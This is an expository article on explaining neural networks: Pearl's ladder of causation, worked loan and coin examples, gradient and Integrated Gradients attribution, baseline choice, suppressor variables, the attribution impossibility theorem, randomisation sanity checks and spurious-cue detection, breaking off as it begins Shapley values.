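# Association-based, intervention-based and counterfactual explanations of neural networks: what each can establish and what it costs

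## Three kinds of question about a neural network

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, a text or a loan application, into an output, such as a label, the next word or a credit score. It computes the output in layers, and the intermediate values are called activations. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which can number in the billions, until its outputs fit a large body of examples. The trained network is hard to understand even for someone who can inspect every parameter. As Freiesleben (2023) points out in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, training selects the parameters for predictive performance, so no single parameter need correspond to anything a person would recognise. Explainable artificial intelligence develops methods for explaining such functions after training.

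Association-based methods read a network's inputs, activations, outputs or gradients (how fast the output changes with each value) without changing them. Intervention-based methods set an input or an internal value and measure the change in output. Counterfactual methods start from one case that has already occurred and work out what would have happened if something had been different. This division comes from the theory of causal inference, where the computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged the three kinds of question as the rungs of a ladder.

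### The ladder of causation

Association, the bottom rung, concerns P(y | x), the probability that an outcome Y has the value y among cases in which a variable X happened to have the value x. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl gives the example that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, which a shop can establish from its records alone. Intervention, the middle rung, concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets X to x from outside. Counterfactuals, the top rung, concern the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was actually x′ and Y was y′. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the top two rungs with aspirin. The interventional question is whether aspirin will cure a headache,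 and the counterfactual question is whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache.

Observing a value and setting it can have different consequences. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) describes an espresso machine with a built-in barometer. The reading is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the barometer and forcing its needle to zero doesn't change that pressure. A common cause can also make observing and setting differ. If a doctor gives expensive treatments to the sickest patients and cheap ones to the healthiest, expensive treatments will be associated with worse outcomes even when both work equally well.

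Calculating with such cases requires a structural causal model, which Bareinboim and colleagues define as having four parts: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; the variables V that the model accounts for; one function for each variable in V, which produces its value from its direct causes and some of the background variables; and a probability distribution over U. The operation do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. Forcing the barometer's needle therefore has no effect on the boiler, because the operation replaces only the barometer's function, and the boiler's function does not include the barometer.

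Interventions and counterfactuals both replace an equation. They part ways over the background variables. For an intervention, Kaddour and colleagues explain, U keeps the distribution it has in the whole population. For a counterfactual, U takes the distribution that remains after one has learned what happened in the case at hand. The computation has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the background factors from the observed case.
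2. Action: replace the equation of the variable that is to be different.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome from the altered equations and the inferred background factors.

The ladder separates three kinds of claim about a language model that are easy to confuse. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for stating interpretability claims in causal terms, uses the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, those activations contain information about refusal. If overwriting them changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal, at least for the prompts tested. A counterfactual claim is that the model would have refused a particular prompt, with which it actually complied, if a certain activation had been different in a specific way.

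### A loan application on each rung

Suppose a lender's network receives an applicant's income I and savings S, and its score is simply the savings figure. Income is an input, but it does not enter into the calculation. Applicants need a score of 3 for approval. Among the people who apply, savings arise as

S = 0.5 × I + U

where U stands for everything besides income that affects savings, such as thrift, family help or medical bills. U has a mean of zero and is independent of income, and the mean income is 6. One applicant has an income of 4 and savings of 1, so the score is 1 and the lender refuses the loan.

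An analyst who has only the lender's records will find that income predicts the score. Applicants with income i have an average score of 0.5 × i, so the average is 2 at an income of 4 and 5 at an income of 10. This association is sound, and the analyst could use it to forecast scores fairly well without seeing the savings column.

If we change the income entry in the refused applicant's file from 4 to 10, leave savings at 1 and run the network again, the score is still 1. No income entry changes the score, for this applicant or any other, so "income has no effect on the score" is true of the network.

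Changing people's actual incomes has a different effect, because their savings change too. Under do(I = 6), everyone has an income of 6, each person's savings become 3 + U, and the average score is 3. The population average was already 3 because the mean income was already 6, but the average within each income group changes. Applicants who had an income of 4 go from an average score of 2 to 3, and those who had an income of 10 go from 5 to 3.

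The refused applicant may want to know what income would have brought approval. Abduction gives the background factor: 1 = 0.5 × 4 + U, so U = −1. Action sets income to some other value i. Prediction gives a score of 0.5 × i − 1, which reaches 3 when i is 8. An income of 6, enough to bring people to the threshold on average, would have left this applicant at 2 and still without a loan. (The nearest counterfactual, the smallest change to the network's inputs that flips the decision, is different again: savings of 3 and the same income as before.)

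In this example, the lender's records also correctly predict the effect of a rise in incomes, because the observed average at income i and the average under do(I = i) are both 0.5 × i. They are equal only because U is independent of income. Suppose instead that wealthy families help their children get well-paid jobs and build up savings, so that the average of U among applicants with income i is 0.25 × (i − 6). Applicants with an income of 10 then have an average score of 6. But raising everyone's income to 10 would bring the average only to 5, because a pay rise does not change the family an applicant comes from. The lender could not use its records of income and savings to tell this situation apart from one in which income itself has the larger effect.

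### Why one rung does not settle the next

Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem shows that data from a lower rung almost never determine the answers on a higher one. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) formulates the theorem in terms of collapse. A higher rung collapses to a lower one for a given structural causal model if every other model that agrees with it on the lower rung also agrees with it on the higher, so that data from the lower rung determine the answers on the higher. The models for which this happens form a set of measure zero, which means that they take up no volume when models are encoded in a suitable way as points in a space. An analyst with only observations can therefore almost never derive the effects of interventions, however many observations there are, and an analyst with both observations and experiments can almost never derive the counterfactuals.

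"Almost never" means something different at each of the two steps. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that, without further assumptions, the second rung never collapses to the first, but the third does collapse to the second in some models. Researchers get around this barrier by assuming something about the equations in advance, such as the independence of U and income in the loan example.

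Two small models illustrate the gap between interventional and counterfactual questions. Let X be a treatment that an experimenter assigns by tossing a fair coin, with 1 for treated and 0 for untreated. Let Y be recovery, and let U be a second, unobserved fair coin. In the first model, Y = U. In the second, Y = X xor U, which is 1 when X and U differ and 0 when they are the same.

| Hidden coin U | Y = U, untreated | Y = U, treated | Y = X xor U, untreated | Y = X xor U, treated |
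|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, each of the four combinations of treatment and recovery occurs a quarter of the time, and half of the patients recover whether the experimenter treats everybody or nobody. No trial of any size could therefore tell the models apart. They differ, however, on what would have happened to an untreated patient who did not recover. Abduction gives U = 0 for this patient under either model. With treatment, the patient would still have been ill if Y = U, but would have recovered if Y = X xor U. The treatment has no effect on anyone in the first model, while in the second it cures half of the patients and harms the other half. The short note *3 layer causal hierarchy* states that a randomised trial can supply the quantities on the middle rung, but that those on the top rung require structural equations, or at least some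 knowledge of their properties.

The gap between association and intervention appears in trained networks. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image classifiers on 60,000 coloured three-digit images in which the hue of the ink was correlated with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. When the experimenters edited one digit at a time, which broke the link between hue and digit, the networks' outputs disagreed with labels based on shape in 26% of the edits, as often as labels based purely on hue did. More images from the original collection could not have exposed the problem, because combinations that break the link never occur there. Khanzadeh and colleagues also devised a procedure that keeps choosing edits on which the remaining hypotheses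 about a network disagree, and stops when no permitted edit separates them. It needed an average of 13.6 edits per image. Its guarantee holds only if the true account of the network is among the initial hypotheses, which the procedure cannot fully check.

Causal questions are easier to answer about a trained network than about a patient, because whoever holds the network has all of its equations. The hierarchy theorem applies to people who have data but lack the equations. Bareinboim and colleagues remark in a footnote that someone who has the equations can simply compute any causal answer or simulate the mechanisms. A language model without randomness in its output is just a function Y = f(X), as Beckers (2025) observes in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, so running it on another prompt gives the counterfactual output, the one it would have produced had it been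 given that prompt.

Most language models in use are random, because they draw each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution. Researchers disagree about how to handle this randomness. Chatzi and colleagues and, independently, Ravfogel and colleagues represent the draw as a deterministic equation with random noise as its background factor. They infer the noise from the actual output and reuse it for the new prompt. The equation they chose favours counterfactual outputs close to the actual one, and using it requires access to the sampling procedure, which the makers of most commercial models do not give. Beckers argues that running the model again on the new prompt is enough, because the output for one prompt carries no information about what the draw would have been for another. Beckers also argues that favouring close outputs makes explanation harder, because the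 aim is to find a small change to the prompt that makes a large difference to the answer.

The two coin models suggest why this dispute is hard to settle by experiment. Both approaches give each output the same probability for each prompt. They differ in how they pair outputs across prompts, and nobody observes such a pair. The choice between them therefore has to depend on what one wants to hold fixed, which depends on the purpose of the explanation. On an actual computer, a pseudo-random number generator makes the draws, so one can also rerun it from the same starting value.

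### Explaining the network and explaining the world

A person can know all of a network's equations without knowing the equations of the world that produced its inputs. In the loan example, anyone could verify by inspecting the network that the score equals savings. But the effect of a pay rise depends on the rule S = 0.5 × I + U, which the network doesn't contain. Freiesleben therefore sorts explanations by whether they explain the model or the phenomenon it models, and by whether they are associative or causal. The running example is a network that predicts the risk of stroke, and each of the four resulting kinds of explanation serves a different user.

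| What needs explaining | Question | Who would ask it about stroke prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Model, associative | How do the inputs go along with the prediction? | A physician who disagrees with a prediction and wants to know which features lay behind it |
| Model, causal | How does changing an input affect the prediction? | An insurer that wants a system clients cannot easily game |
| Phenomenon, associative | How do the features go along with actual strokes? | A scientist looking for unknown predictors of stroke |
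| Phenomenon, causal | How does changing a feature affect actual strokes? | A patient who wants to lower the risk |

An explanation that is useful to one of these users may be useless to another. A patient who learns which changes to the form's entries would lower the predicted risk has learned how the predictor behaves, but some of those changes may not improve the health of the patient's arteries.

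The applicant's figure of 8 comes from both an equation about the world, for how savings depend on income, and the network's rule that the score equals savings. It concerns only the lender's decision, and the example has no equation for whether a person with an income of 8 would repay the loan. Freiesleben objects on this ground to advice that aims only to change the prediction, arguing that it can teach people to game the predictor and that recommendations should therefore target changes that improve the real outcome.

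### The dispute over attribution methods

The distinction between network and world also explains much of a disagreement over how to label attribution methods, which give each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. Joshi and colleagues place all of these methods on the bottom rung because none of them intervenes on the data-generating process, that is, on the world. The methods they place there include LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input, and SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors.

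That is true, but LIME does change inputs. It blanks out patches of an image or sets features to zero, runs the network on the result and records the output. Elsewhere in the same paper, Joshi and colleagues put input changes on the middle rung, counting a change of prompt as an intervention, written do(x = x′). They are even less consistent about feature removal. They count the difference between the output for a full input and the output with one feature removed as associational evidence when it is measured on a single input, but as interventional evidence when it is averaged over many. Averaging makes a finding more general, but it is difficult to see how it could turn an observation into an intervention.

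Before that paper, Moraffah, Karami and colleagues had already placed attribution at the bottom in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020), an early survey of the field from a causal perspective. They used Pearl's three levels as levels of interpretability and assigned what they called traditional methods, including LIME and saliency maps, mainly to the lowest, statistical level. They argued that such methods cannot estimate how altering a feature would change a prediction, which seems inconsistent with their own description of how LIME perturbs its inputs. The more lasting part of the survey is its account of work that treats the network itself as a structural causal model, in which each neuron is a variable that can be intervened on with do().

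One of the measures they describe, due to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, can give a different effect when the causal model changes. It takes the average output after setting a neuron to a value α and subtracts a baseline, which is the mean of that average over the different values of α. For the lender's network by itself, with savings distributed as they are among applicants, setting the income input to 4 gives an average score of 3. The baseline is also 3, so the effect is zero. Setting the savings input to 1 gives an effect of 1 − 3 = −2. Adding the equation for savings makes the intervention apply to people's incomes rather than to an entry in a form. An income of 4 then gives an average score of 2 and an effect of −1.

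Zero and −1 are both correctly calculated causal effects of income on the score, so neither is associational. Joshi and colleagues are right to resist concluding from the zero that income does not matter to who gets a loan. The zero means only that this entry does not affect the output. Naming only the rung does not rule out the mistaken inference. The label must also state what was intervened on, which for most attribution methods that alter inputs is the network.

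There is some evidence that loose wording is common, at least in research on networks' internals. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than their methods support. The figure is tentative because language models did the annotation under human oversight, the selection of papers was not formally stratified, and the strength of each claim was judged from verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use without meaning anything causal.

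Gradients are the only family that fits naturally on the bottom rung if methods are classified by procedure, because computing the gradient at an applicant's file changes nothing in the file. For the lender's network, the gradient is 0 for income and 1 for savings, which matches the result of editing the form. They match because a gradient is by definition the change in score per unit change in an input, in the limit of ever smaller changes. If a network's score is linear in its inputs, the same rate holds for large changes too. Real networks are not linear, so the gradient at one point may be a poor guide to what happens a short distance away.

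## Attributing an output to input features with gradients

Many attribution methods use gradients, which are easy to obtain because the software that trains a network already computes them. The simplest take the gradient at a single input, and much of the later work addresses the limits of this local view.

### Saliency maps and gradient times input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made saliency maps for image classifiers by treating the network as if it were linear near the image in question. If S(I) is the score that the network gives image I for some class, then near a particular image I₀

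S(I) ≈ w · I + b

where w is the gradient of S at I₀. The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of its entry in w. In a colour image each pixel has three entries, and the map uses the largest. A pixel is therefore salient if a small change to it would move the class score a lot.

Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they tested this in a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. They expanded each map into a region, drew a box around it and had an error rate of 46.4%. The winning entry had an error rate of 29.9%, but it was trained on object positions, while Simonyan's network was trained only on image labels. This shows that the gradient carries information about where an object is, but it is weaker evidence about what the network relied on, because a classifier may also use the context, such as the leaf under a butterfly.

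Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by its feature's value. For the refused loan applicant, whose score was the savings figure, this gives 0 × 4 = 0 for income and 1 × 1 = 1 for savings. The products add up to the score of 1, as they always do for a linear function with no constant term.

Both methods break down where the output has levelled off. The standard example comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). It is a network with one input,

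f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU(a) equals a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. But lowering x to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0, and x is the only input the network has. The zero is correct for small changes, since moving x from 2 to 1.9 does nothing. It is useless to someone who wants to know what the output of 1 depends on.

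### Integrated Gradients

To solve this problem, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of features, to the actual input x. The attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

which is the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value, multiplied by the average gradient along the path. In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1.

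This equals f(2) − f(0), as it should. Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, the software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path, so Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the attributions add up to approximately the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline.

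Lerma and Lucas later showed that the original statement of completeness was slightly too general. The gradient has to exist at almost every point of the path, not just at almost every point of the input space. For the function max(x₁, x₂), the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the line where the two inputs are equal, and the gradient doesn't exist anywhere on that line.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from axioms. They had found no experiment that could separate a fault in the attribution method from a fault in the network or an artefact of altering the data. Their axioms include these:

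- If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this in the saturation example.
- A feature on which the function does not depend gets zero.
- Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however much they differ inside.
- The attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.

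Many paths from the baseline to the input satisfy these axioms and completeness, but only the straight line also gives equal attributions to interchangeable features with equal values. Averaging over several paths can also satisfy all of these conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, reports that later work found other sets of axioms that single out Integrated Gradients. It adds that each result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the results don't establish that this method must be chosen over others.

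The axioms also do not determine what an individual attribution means. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂, because x₁ is the smaller of the two all along the path. But setting x₂ to its baseline value of 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. The attributions sum to the effect of an intervention, replacing the entire input with the baseline, but one feature's attribution need not be the effect of changing that feature.

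### The choice of baseline

Every attribution from Integrated Gradients is relative to a baseline. In the saturation example, a baseline of 1 would give x = 2 an attribution of 0, because f(2) and f(1) are equal. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline, whose class scores are close to zero. A black pixel then gets an attribution of zero whatever the network does with it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero.

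This is a serious problem in medicine, where dark areas can be a sign of disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of pressure recordings from the oesophagus. Some disorders appear as missing pressure, recorded as low values, so a baseline of zeros suppresses the attribution where the disorder is. They propose instead generating a version of the same patient's image without the signs of disease and using that as the baseline. On three sets of medical images, this gave more faithful and better-located attributions than baselines of zeros, blur or noise, and than averaging over baselines from the training data.

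Geiger and colleagues also prove that the error in the attributions is at most a constant times the distance between the baseline used and a perfect one, which would differ from the input only in the features responsible for the prediction. This supports their approach, but some of the improvement is automatic because the map depends on the generator as well as the network. Any pixel the generator leaves unchanged gets zero attribution, so the map will look clean if the generator changes only the diseased area. If the generator leaves a hospital's tag in place, the tag will also get zero, even if the network relies on it.

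### Suppressor variables

An attribution can be right about the network and still mislead people about the world. Haufe and colleagues showed this in 2014 with small linear examples, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, later extended the analysis to many methods. Let z be the label to predict, either 1 or −1, and let d be a disturbance that is independent of it. The network receives two measurements:

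x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

For example, one microphone might record a voice, z, plus the hum of a machine as x₁, while another records only the hum as x₂. The function f = x₁ − x₂ equals z, so it predicts the label perfectly. On its own, x₂ contains no information about z, but subtracting it removes the hum from x₁. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

The gradient of f is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. If z = 1 and d = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros assigns them attributions of 4 and −3. A reader might wrongly conclude that high values of x₂ are a sign that z is −1. In the lender's network, by contrast, income predicted the score well but had a gradient of zero.

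Wilming and colleagues generalise the example to two features with correlated noise. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best possible classifier gives x₂ a weight of −c × s₁/s₂ for every unit of weight on x₁. The suppressor therefore has some weight whenever the noise is correlated, and this can be more than twice the weight of the informative feature. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all assign it importance. The methods that gave it exactly zero all use the correlations in the data. The simplest of them takes the covariance between each feature and the output, which in the microphone example is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in experiments that many popular methods did poorly on a benchmark built around such features. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024)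 lists the methods with this behaviour and calls them "suppressor attributors".

Whether the behaviour is a defect depends on the question. Wilming and colleagues tentatively define an important feature as one that has a statistical association with the target, and by that definition any weight on x₂ is a mistake. But x₂ does have a causal influence on the classifier's decision, since raising it by 2 lowers f by 2, although they warn that inferring such an influence would be wrong. The covariance method has the opposite problem, because an engineer who trusted its score of zero for x₂ might unplug the second microphone, and the classifier would lose the signal it uses to remove the hum.

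### The impossibility theorem

The suppressor example concerns what attributions reveal about the data. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raised a more basic doubt, over what attributions reveal about the network. They asked whether a user who sees only the attributions for an input can tell how the output would change if one feature changed. They call this "counterfactual model behaviour", though observing it requires only editing one entry of the input and rerunning the network.

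They set the problem up as a hypothesis test about how the output behaves as feature j of an input x moves between xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ, for some distance δ, while the other features stay fixed. The null hypothesis is that the output follows one function, g₀, over this range, and the alternative is that it follows a different one, g₁. For example, g₀ might rise and g₁ might fall. The user applies a rule, possibly a random one, to the attributions to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis.

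The specificity of a rule is the probability that it correctly keeps the null hypothesis, taken for the network on which it does worst among all those that follow g₀. Its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly rejects the null hypothesis, again in the worst case among the networks that follow g₁. The theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete. Its attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline, which may be a single input or a whole distribution.
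- The method is linear. If f is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- The baseline has some probability of falling outside the range from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ, within a wider interval of possible values for feature j.
- The class of possible networks is rich enough. It includes the functions that follow g₀ or g₁ inside the range and continue in straight pieces outside it.

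ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the last condition whenever g₀ and g₁ are themselves made of straight pieces. Under these conditions, every rule satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects the null hypothesis with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. No rule based on the attributions can guarantee a higher sum. The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and the most common form of SHAP, since both are complete and linear.

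The proof changes the function outside the region that the question concerns. Suppose f depends only on feature j. By linearity and completeness, the attribution to feature j is then the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. A function can follow g₀ near x and be changed farther away so that the baseline average, and therefore the attribution, takes any chosen value. A second function can follow g₁ near x and have the same attribution. The two networks behave differently near x, but the user sees the same attribution for both. If the rule rejects the null hypothesis with probability t given this attribution, its specificity is at most 1 − t and its sensitivity at most t.

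Three functions of one variable show how this happens, with an input of x = 1, a baseline of 0 and a range from 0.5 to 1.5.

| Function | Value below 0.5 | Value from 0.5 upwards | Integrated Gradients at x = 1 | Gradient at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3x | 2 − x | 1 | −1 |
| C | 5 − 9x | x | −4 | 1 |

A and B have the same attribution, but raising x increases A's output and decreases B's. A and C are identical over the whole range, yet their attributions have opposite signs. These mismatches come from what the functions do between 0 and 0.5, which doesn't affect what would happen near 1.

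The result affects two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, or advice on how to change an input to get a better outcome. A rule based on a feature's attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing whether to raise or lower the feature. The other is the search for spurious features, which the network should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Neither a zero attribution nor a large one establishes whether the output is sensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival, which the values alone could not establish.

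The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be much better behaved than functions designed to cause problems. Bilodeau and colleagues give two replies to this objection. The first is that the problem also arises on average in very simple families of functions. One example is f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the baseline has a mean of 0 and a mean square m between ½ and 1. At x = 1, the gradient is 2a − 1, while a complete attribution must be a(1 − m) − 1. These have opposite signs when a lies between ½ and 1/(1 − m), which happens for more than 28% of these functions.

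The second reply is a set of experiments on eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, with ten networks trained on each. For a sample of test inputs, the experiments moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the network's response. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method was close to chance, but this result deserves less weight because the features were single pixels and people usually read attribution maps by region.

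The theorem does not rule out every use of attributions. They generally do identify the behaviour of linear functions. The gradient still reliably indicates the effect of sufficiently small changes to the input, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a rule based on it can reach a specificity and a sensitivity of 1 for such changes. Completeness also still holds, so the attributions add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at the baseline. Someone who has further knowledge of the network, for instance that it is nearly linear between the baseline and the input, can also draw conclusions that the theorem does not rule out.

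For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest simply running the network on altered inputs. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, pick n values for it at random within the range, run the network on each, and report a dependence if the output ever changes. This never raises a false alarm, but it can miss a real effect. Suppose the output cannot change by more than L per unit of the feature. A departure of size ε in the middle of a range of width δ must then extend at least ε/L to either side, so each run has a chance of at least 2ε/(Lδ) of landing on it. The probability of detecting it in n runs is at least

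1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Five runs are enough for a probability of 92% when L = 1, the output change is 0.01 and the feature range is 0.05. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs.

### Randomisation tests

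An attribution method can also fail by producing maps that hardly depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this failure. In one, they replaced the trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Maps that stay the same cannot help anyone debug the network or learn how the images relate to their labels.

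Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, a coarser map based on the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed. It discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU, which produces sharp, attractive pictures, but these barely changed even when every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a network.

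For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar, but the rank correlation of signed attributions fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input (or by its difference from the baseline), so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is noise. People who judge such maps by eye can therefore easily mistake the object's outline for evidence about the network.

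Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned these tests in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They pointed out that if an image contains a single centred object, a correct map may highlight that object for both a trained and a random network. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks would differ. In one, the network had to name a particular object in a pair, such as an espresso next to a baboon. With both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients, the random network's map covered both objects, while the trained network's map covered only the espresso. They concluded that the failures reported in 2018 may have come from the choice of task, and that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

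Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found two further problems with the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, the usual measure of similarity between maps gives the best scores to methods whose maps are random noise, so a noisy method can beat an informative one. Second, a faithful map should not change completely when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it whatever the upper layers do, so the map must leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did poorly on the randomisation test but clearly better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients on a test that blurred patches of the image and measured the effect on the output.

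A method that fails the test on a suitable task is probably a bad tool for debugging, but passing proves little. The test is still used, sometimes to support stronger claims. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, found that the maps changed greatly, and took this to suggest that they highlight the regions the model actually relies on. Pure noise would also have passed, so the result shows only that the maps depend on the parameters.

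### Finding a spurious cue that nobody suspects

Attributions would be especially valuable if people could use them to find faults they had not thought of. Sundararajan and colleagues report two encouraging cases. They used Integrated Gradients on a network that classified questions by the type of answer required, and discovered that it treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, they noticed that atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions, which led them to a flaw in the network's architecture. But these are anecdotes from the inventors of the method, and we cannot tell from them how often such flaws go unnoticed.

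Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds on images in which one class carried an irrelevant cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). They then used four gradient-based methods to produce maps for these flawed networks and for sound ones, and compared the maps on a similarity measure where 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate.

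When the tag was in the image, the maps did highlight it. On the hand X-rays, the flawed networks' maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marks only the tag. But the sound networks, which did not use the tag, still produced maps that scored 0.46 to 0.61 on tagged images. A bright tag in the map is therefore rather weak evidence that the network relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

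The harder case is a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. The maps of flawed and sound networks then had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. The paper treats this as a failure to reveal the flaw, but by its own scale the lower figures mean that the maps were quite different. That difference may be of little use to someone who has no second network for comparison.

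A study with 200 participants gives firmer evidence. They saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. Participants who were given neither a warning about spurious cues nor an explanation gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 4, the same as the sound one. With SmoothGrad maps, the median for the flawed classifier fell to 3, so the maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject it. Adding a warning did not lower it further. The median fell to 2 only among people who had the warning and saw TCAV results, which measure how strongly the output depends on a concept the user specifies.

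*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. The two positions are partly compatible, because an explanation can contain a detectable trace of a flaw that people still fail to notice or understand.

Adebayo and colleagues determined which of their networks were flawed without using attributions. They added the cue to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with it. They classed a network as flawed if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time. Anyone who suspects a particular cue and can edit it into an image can run the same test, which gives a more direct answer than an attribution map. Attributions would add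 most when nobody has a particular cue in mind, but in the user study they did not lead people in that situation to reject the flawed classifier.

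## Shapley values and the treatment of missing features

Integrated Gradients moves all features from their baseline values to their actual values at the same time. Calculating Shapley values involves adding features one at a time, which requires a rule for the output when only some of the features are known.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. Imagine that the members join one at a time and that each receives the resulting rise in earnings. The amount depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order of joining. To explain a network, we treat the features as the members and the output as their earnings. Let v(T) be the output when only the features in the set T are known. With n features in total, the value of feature i is

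φᵢ = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

The sum runs over all sets T that do not contain i, and |T| is the number of features in T. The fraction is the share of feature orders in which the features in T, and no others, come before i. The values add up to the network's output minus v(∅), where v(∅) is normally the average output. Only this formula has that property and also meets three other conditions. Features that never change v get zero, features with the same effect on v get equal values, and the values for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of the two networks' values.

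These conditions leave the choice of v open. The lender's network takes both an income and a savings figure, so to compute v for income alone, we have to substitute something for the savings.

### Two rules for the missing features

The conditional rule averages the output over cases that share the known values:

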